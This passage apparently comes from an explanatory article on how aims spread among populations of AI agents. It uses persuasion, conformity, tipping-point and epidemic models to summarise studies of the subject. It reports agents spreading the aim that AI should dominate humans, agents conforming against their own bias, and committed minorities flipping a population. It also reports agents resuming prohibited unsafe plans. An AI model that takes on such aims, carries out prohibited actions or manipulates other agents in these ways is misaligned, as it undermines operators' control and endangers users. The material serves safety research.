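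Biologists see the same effects in plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another and that often slow their hosts' reproduction. Billiard, Collet and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of competition and horizontal trait inheritance on invasion*, showed that such transfer can reverse the direction of selection. In one of their examples, a trait cuts its carriers' birth rate from 1 to 0.5 but spreads by contact at a rate of 0.7. Their formula gives a single carrier a 17% chance of taking over. They also proved that equal transfer in both directions always helps a harmful trait invade and hinders a beneficial one.

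Horizontal spread can also favour cooperation. Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2021) found in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* that cooperation evolves more easily when individuals can pick it up from one another. In the persuasion formula, a rare selfish type that earns nothing can never become more common if enforcers are at least as persuasive as selfish agents.

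### How persuasive a single agent can be

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents work on a shared coding project, without copying any of them. One agent was converted from the start, with instructions to spread an idea through direct messages. The researchers counted another agent as converted if its own memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

Harmless ideas, such as devotion to whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Adding a brief warning to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune.

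These results suggest that q_S is low for harmful aims in some recent models and that operators can lower it with little effort. The results probably overstate the danger from an accidental variant, because the researchers used repeated mutation and selection to find wording that spreads well. But similar selection could happen without a researcher. When agents rephrase an aim as they pass it on, the most persuasive versions reach the most agents, regardless of how well those agents do their work, so q_S may rise over time.

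### Following the majority

The persuasion formula assumes that one speaker can convert a listener, whatever the other agents think. Sociologists call this simple contagion. In complex contagion, a listener converts only after hearing the same thing from several others.

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, tested which kind of contagion applies to language models. They told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim, such as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and recorded the probability that it would accept the claim too. As the number of peers increased, this probability stayed low at first and then rose steeply, as in complex contagion. For a plausible claim, it passed 50% once three expert peers had accepted, or more than nine unreliable ones. The agent's assigned character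 mattered even more. Credulous agents accepted a claim after a single endorsement, while highly sceptical ones never did. The two models tested were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the exact thresholds may not apply to current agents.

The broadest study of such conformity, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), covers nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. It mostly used populations of 50 agents. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it the opinions of all the others and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory, even of its own previous opinion.

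Two forces explained the answers for almost all models and opinion pairs. Let v be an opinion's lead, meaning the share of agents that support it minus the share that support the other one. The probability that an agent chooses this opinion is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta(v+b)}}$$

Here β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and b is the model's own bias towards the opinion. With β = 2 and no bias, an agent that sees a 75–25 split joins the majority 88% of the time.

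If β is above 1 and the bias is small enough, the population has two stable states, one of which goes against the model's own preference. At β = 2, for example, the bias must be below about 0.27 in either direction. Both conditions held for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction by starting populations with 95% of agents on the side the model disfavoured. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs whose populations stayed on that side from those whose populations moved to the favoured side.

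### Tipping points

De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. In one test, 50 ordinary Gemma agents favoured gender self-identification over biological sex classification. When 35 stubborn agents with the opposite opinion joined, the ordinary agents switched, and they kept the new opinion after the stubborn agents had left. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, because the model's bias was too strong for a second stable state.

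The tipping point is the number of stubborn agents needed to force a switch. It can be calculated from β and b, and the predictions matched the experiments closely. With β = 2 and b = 0.1, the formula gives about 28 stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones to move a population away from the opinion it prefers, and about 11 to move it back. Removing the agents that caused the switch would therefore not reverse it. The operator would have to add stubborn agents of its own or reset enough of the converted ones.

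Banerjee and Moghaddas saw similar persistence. Their agents reached a consensus under pressure from permanent believers and kept it after the pressure fell to zero.

A tipping point differs from fixation starting from one copy. In the Moran process, the descendants of a single neutral variant can reach any number by luck. Under conformity with β = 2 and no bias, about 2% of agents hold the minority opinion at any moment, but they keep returning to the majority opinion, so one more dissenter makes practically no difference. A switch needs either a committed minority or a run of luck so rare that the expected wait grows exponentially with the population. Even after a switch, the new majority opinion isn't fixed, since a few agents will always pick the other one.

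The main danger is therefore an event that converts many agents at once, such as a bad edit to a shared file. Agents might also overestimate how common an opinion is. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the majority they see, so a minority that posts more than everyone else can have as much influence as a larger one.

How large a committed minority has to be varies enormously. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, give earlier estimates of 25% from experiments with people, 10% to 40% from theory, and 2% to 67% for AI populations. Their own simulations had 10,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to say the same word, using response probabilities extracted from four language models. For each pair of words, the researchers established one word as the convention and looked for the smallest committed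 minority that could replace it. The medians for well-mixed populations were:

| Model | To replace the word the population prefers | To replace the other word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 23% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 26% |

(On uneven networks, far fewer committed agents were enough if they held the best-connected positions.)

The 0.2% for Llama is only 20 agents in 10,000, so a very small committed minority can be enough to end a convention that goes against the model's bias. Unlike a single variant in the Moran process, these committed agents cannot be converted or deleted. In the persuasion chain, even one such selfish agent would make an eventual takeover certain, because the number of selfish agents could never fall to zero, but the takeover could take an extremely long time.

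None of these experiments shows that a working agent would adopt a harmful aim because most of the agents around it had. De Marzo and colleagues call a population misaligned if it settles on the opinion its model would not otherwise favour, and the opinion pairs they tested include pizza and pasta. The agents saw no arguments, had no task, and had reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. Rewording the question also moved some opinion pairs across the boundary. The finding that does carry over to working agents is that testing them one at a time can miss a problem, because an agent that gives the preferred answer alone may give the other one in a group.

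### When agents can drop the behaviour again

In the persuasion chain, a selfish agent stays selfish until an enforcer converts it or the operator replaces it. Real agents may also abandon an aim by themselves, or lose it when the operator clears their memory, which is the equivalent of recovery in an epidemic model.

In the simplest such model, a converted agent can recover at any time and can then catch the behaviour again. Let R₀ be the number of agents that one converted agent would convert, on average, before recovering, if all the others were still unaffected. If R₀ is below 1, the behaviour dies out. If it is above 1 and the behaviour gets past its first few carriers, it settles at a share of

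$$1-\frac{1}{R_0}$$

At R₀ = 2, half the agents have the behaviour at any time. It stops growing there because converted agents meet fewer unconverted ones as it spreads, while each converted agent still recovers at the same rate. With 100 agents, the behaviour would then last roughly 100 million times as long as an average agent takes to recover. Its chance of permanent takeover is still zero, because even if all 100 agents had it at once, one of them would soon recover. As with the free-riding variant, someone who calculated only the fixation probability would miss the problem.

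In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), alarm spread through a simulated crowd of language-model agents, and the average share of alarmed agents settled above zero.

A costly trait can also stop spreading partway through a population, even without recovery. In the example from Billiard and colleagues, the trait takes over completely if each individual's contact rate doesn't depend on population size. If contacts become rarer as the population shrinks, the trait slows its own spread by shrinking the population, and it settles at 57% of the population.

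*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proposes an epidemic model of how an unsafe plan spreads between agents. An affected agent can recover by correcting itself, or the operator can quarantine or reset it, but recovery does not make it immune. When all agents are alike, R₀ is the number of other agents that receive the plan from one affected agent before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that each of them adopts it. Operators can therefore lower R₀ by restricting communication, making agents less likely to adopt the plan, or resetting affected agents sooner.

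Only the chance of adoption has some experimental support. Agents in four model setups carried out prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of tasks they resumed partway through an unsafe plan. At an adoption chance of 40%, R₀ would exceed 1 if an affected agent passed its plan to more than 2.5 others on average. However, the researchers presented the plan as the agent's own unfinished work, and agents might find it easier to reject a message from a colleague. The researchers didn't measure how often agents pass plans on or how quickly agents recover, so R₀ for real deployments is unknown.
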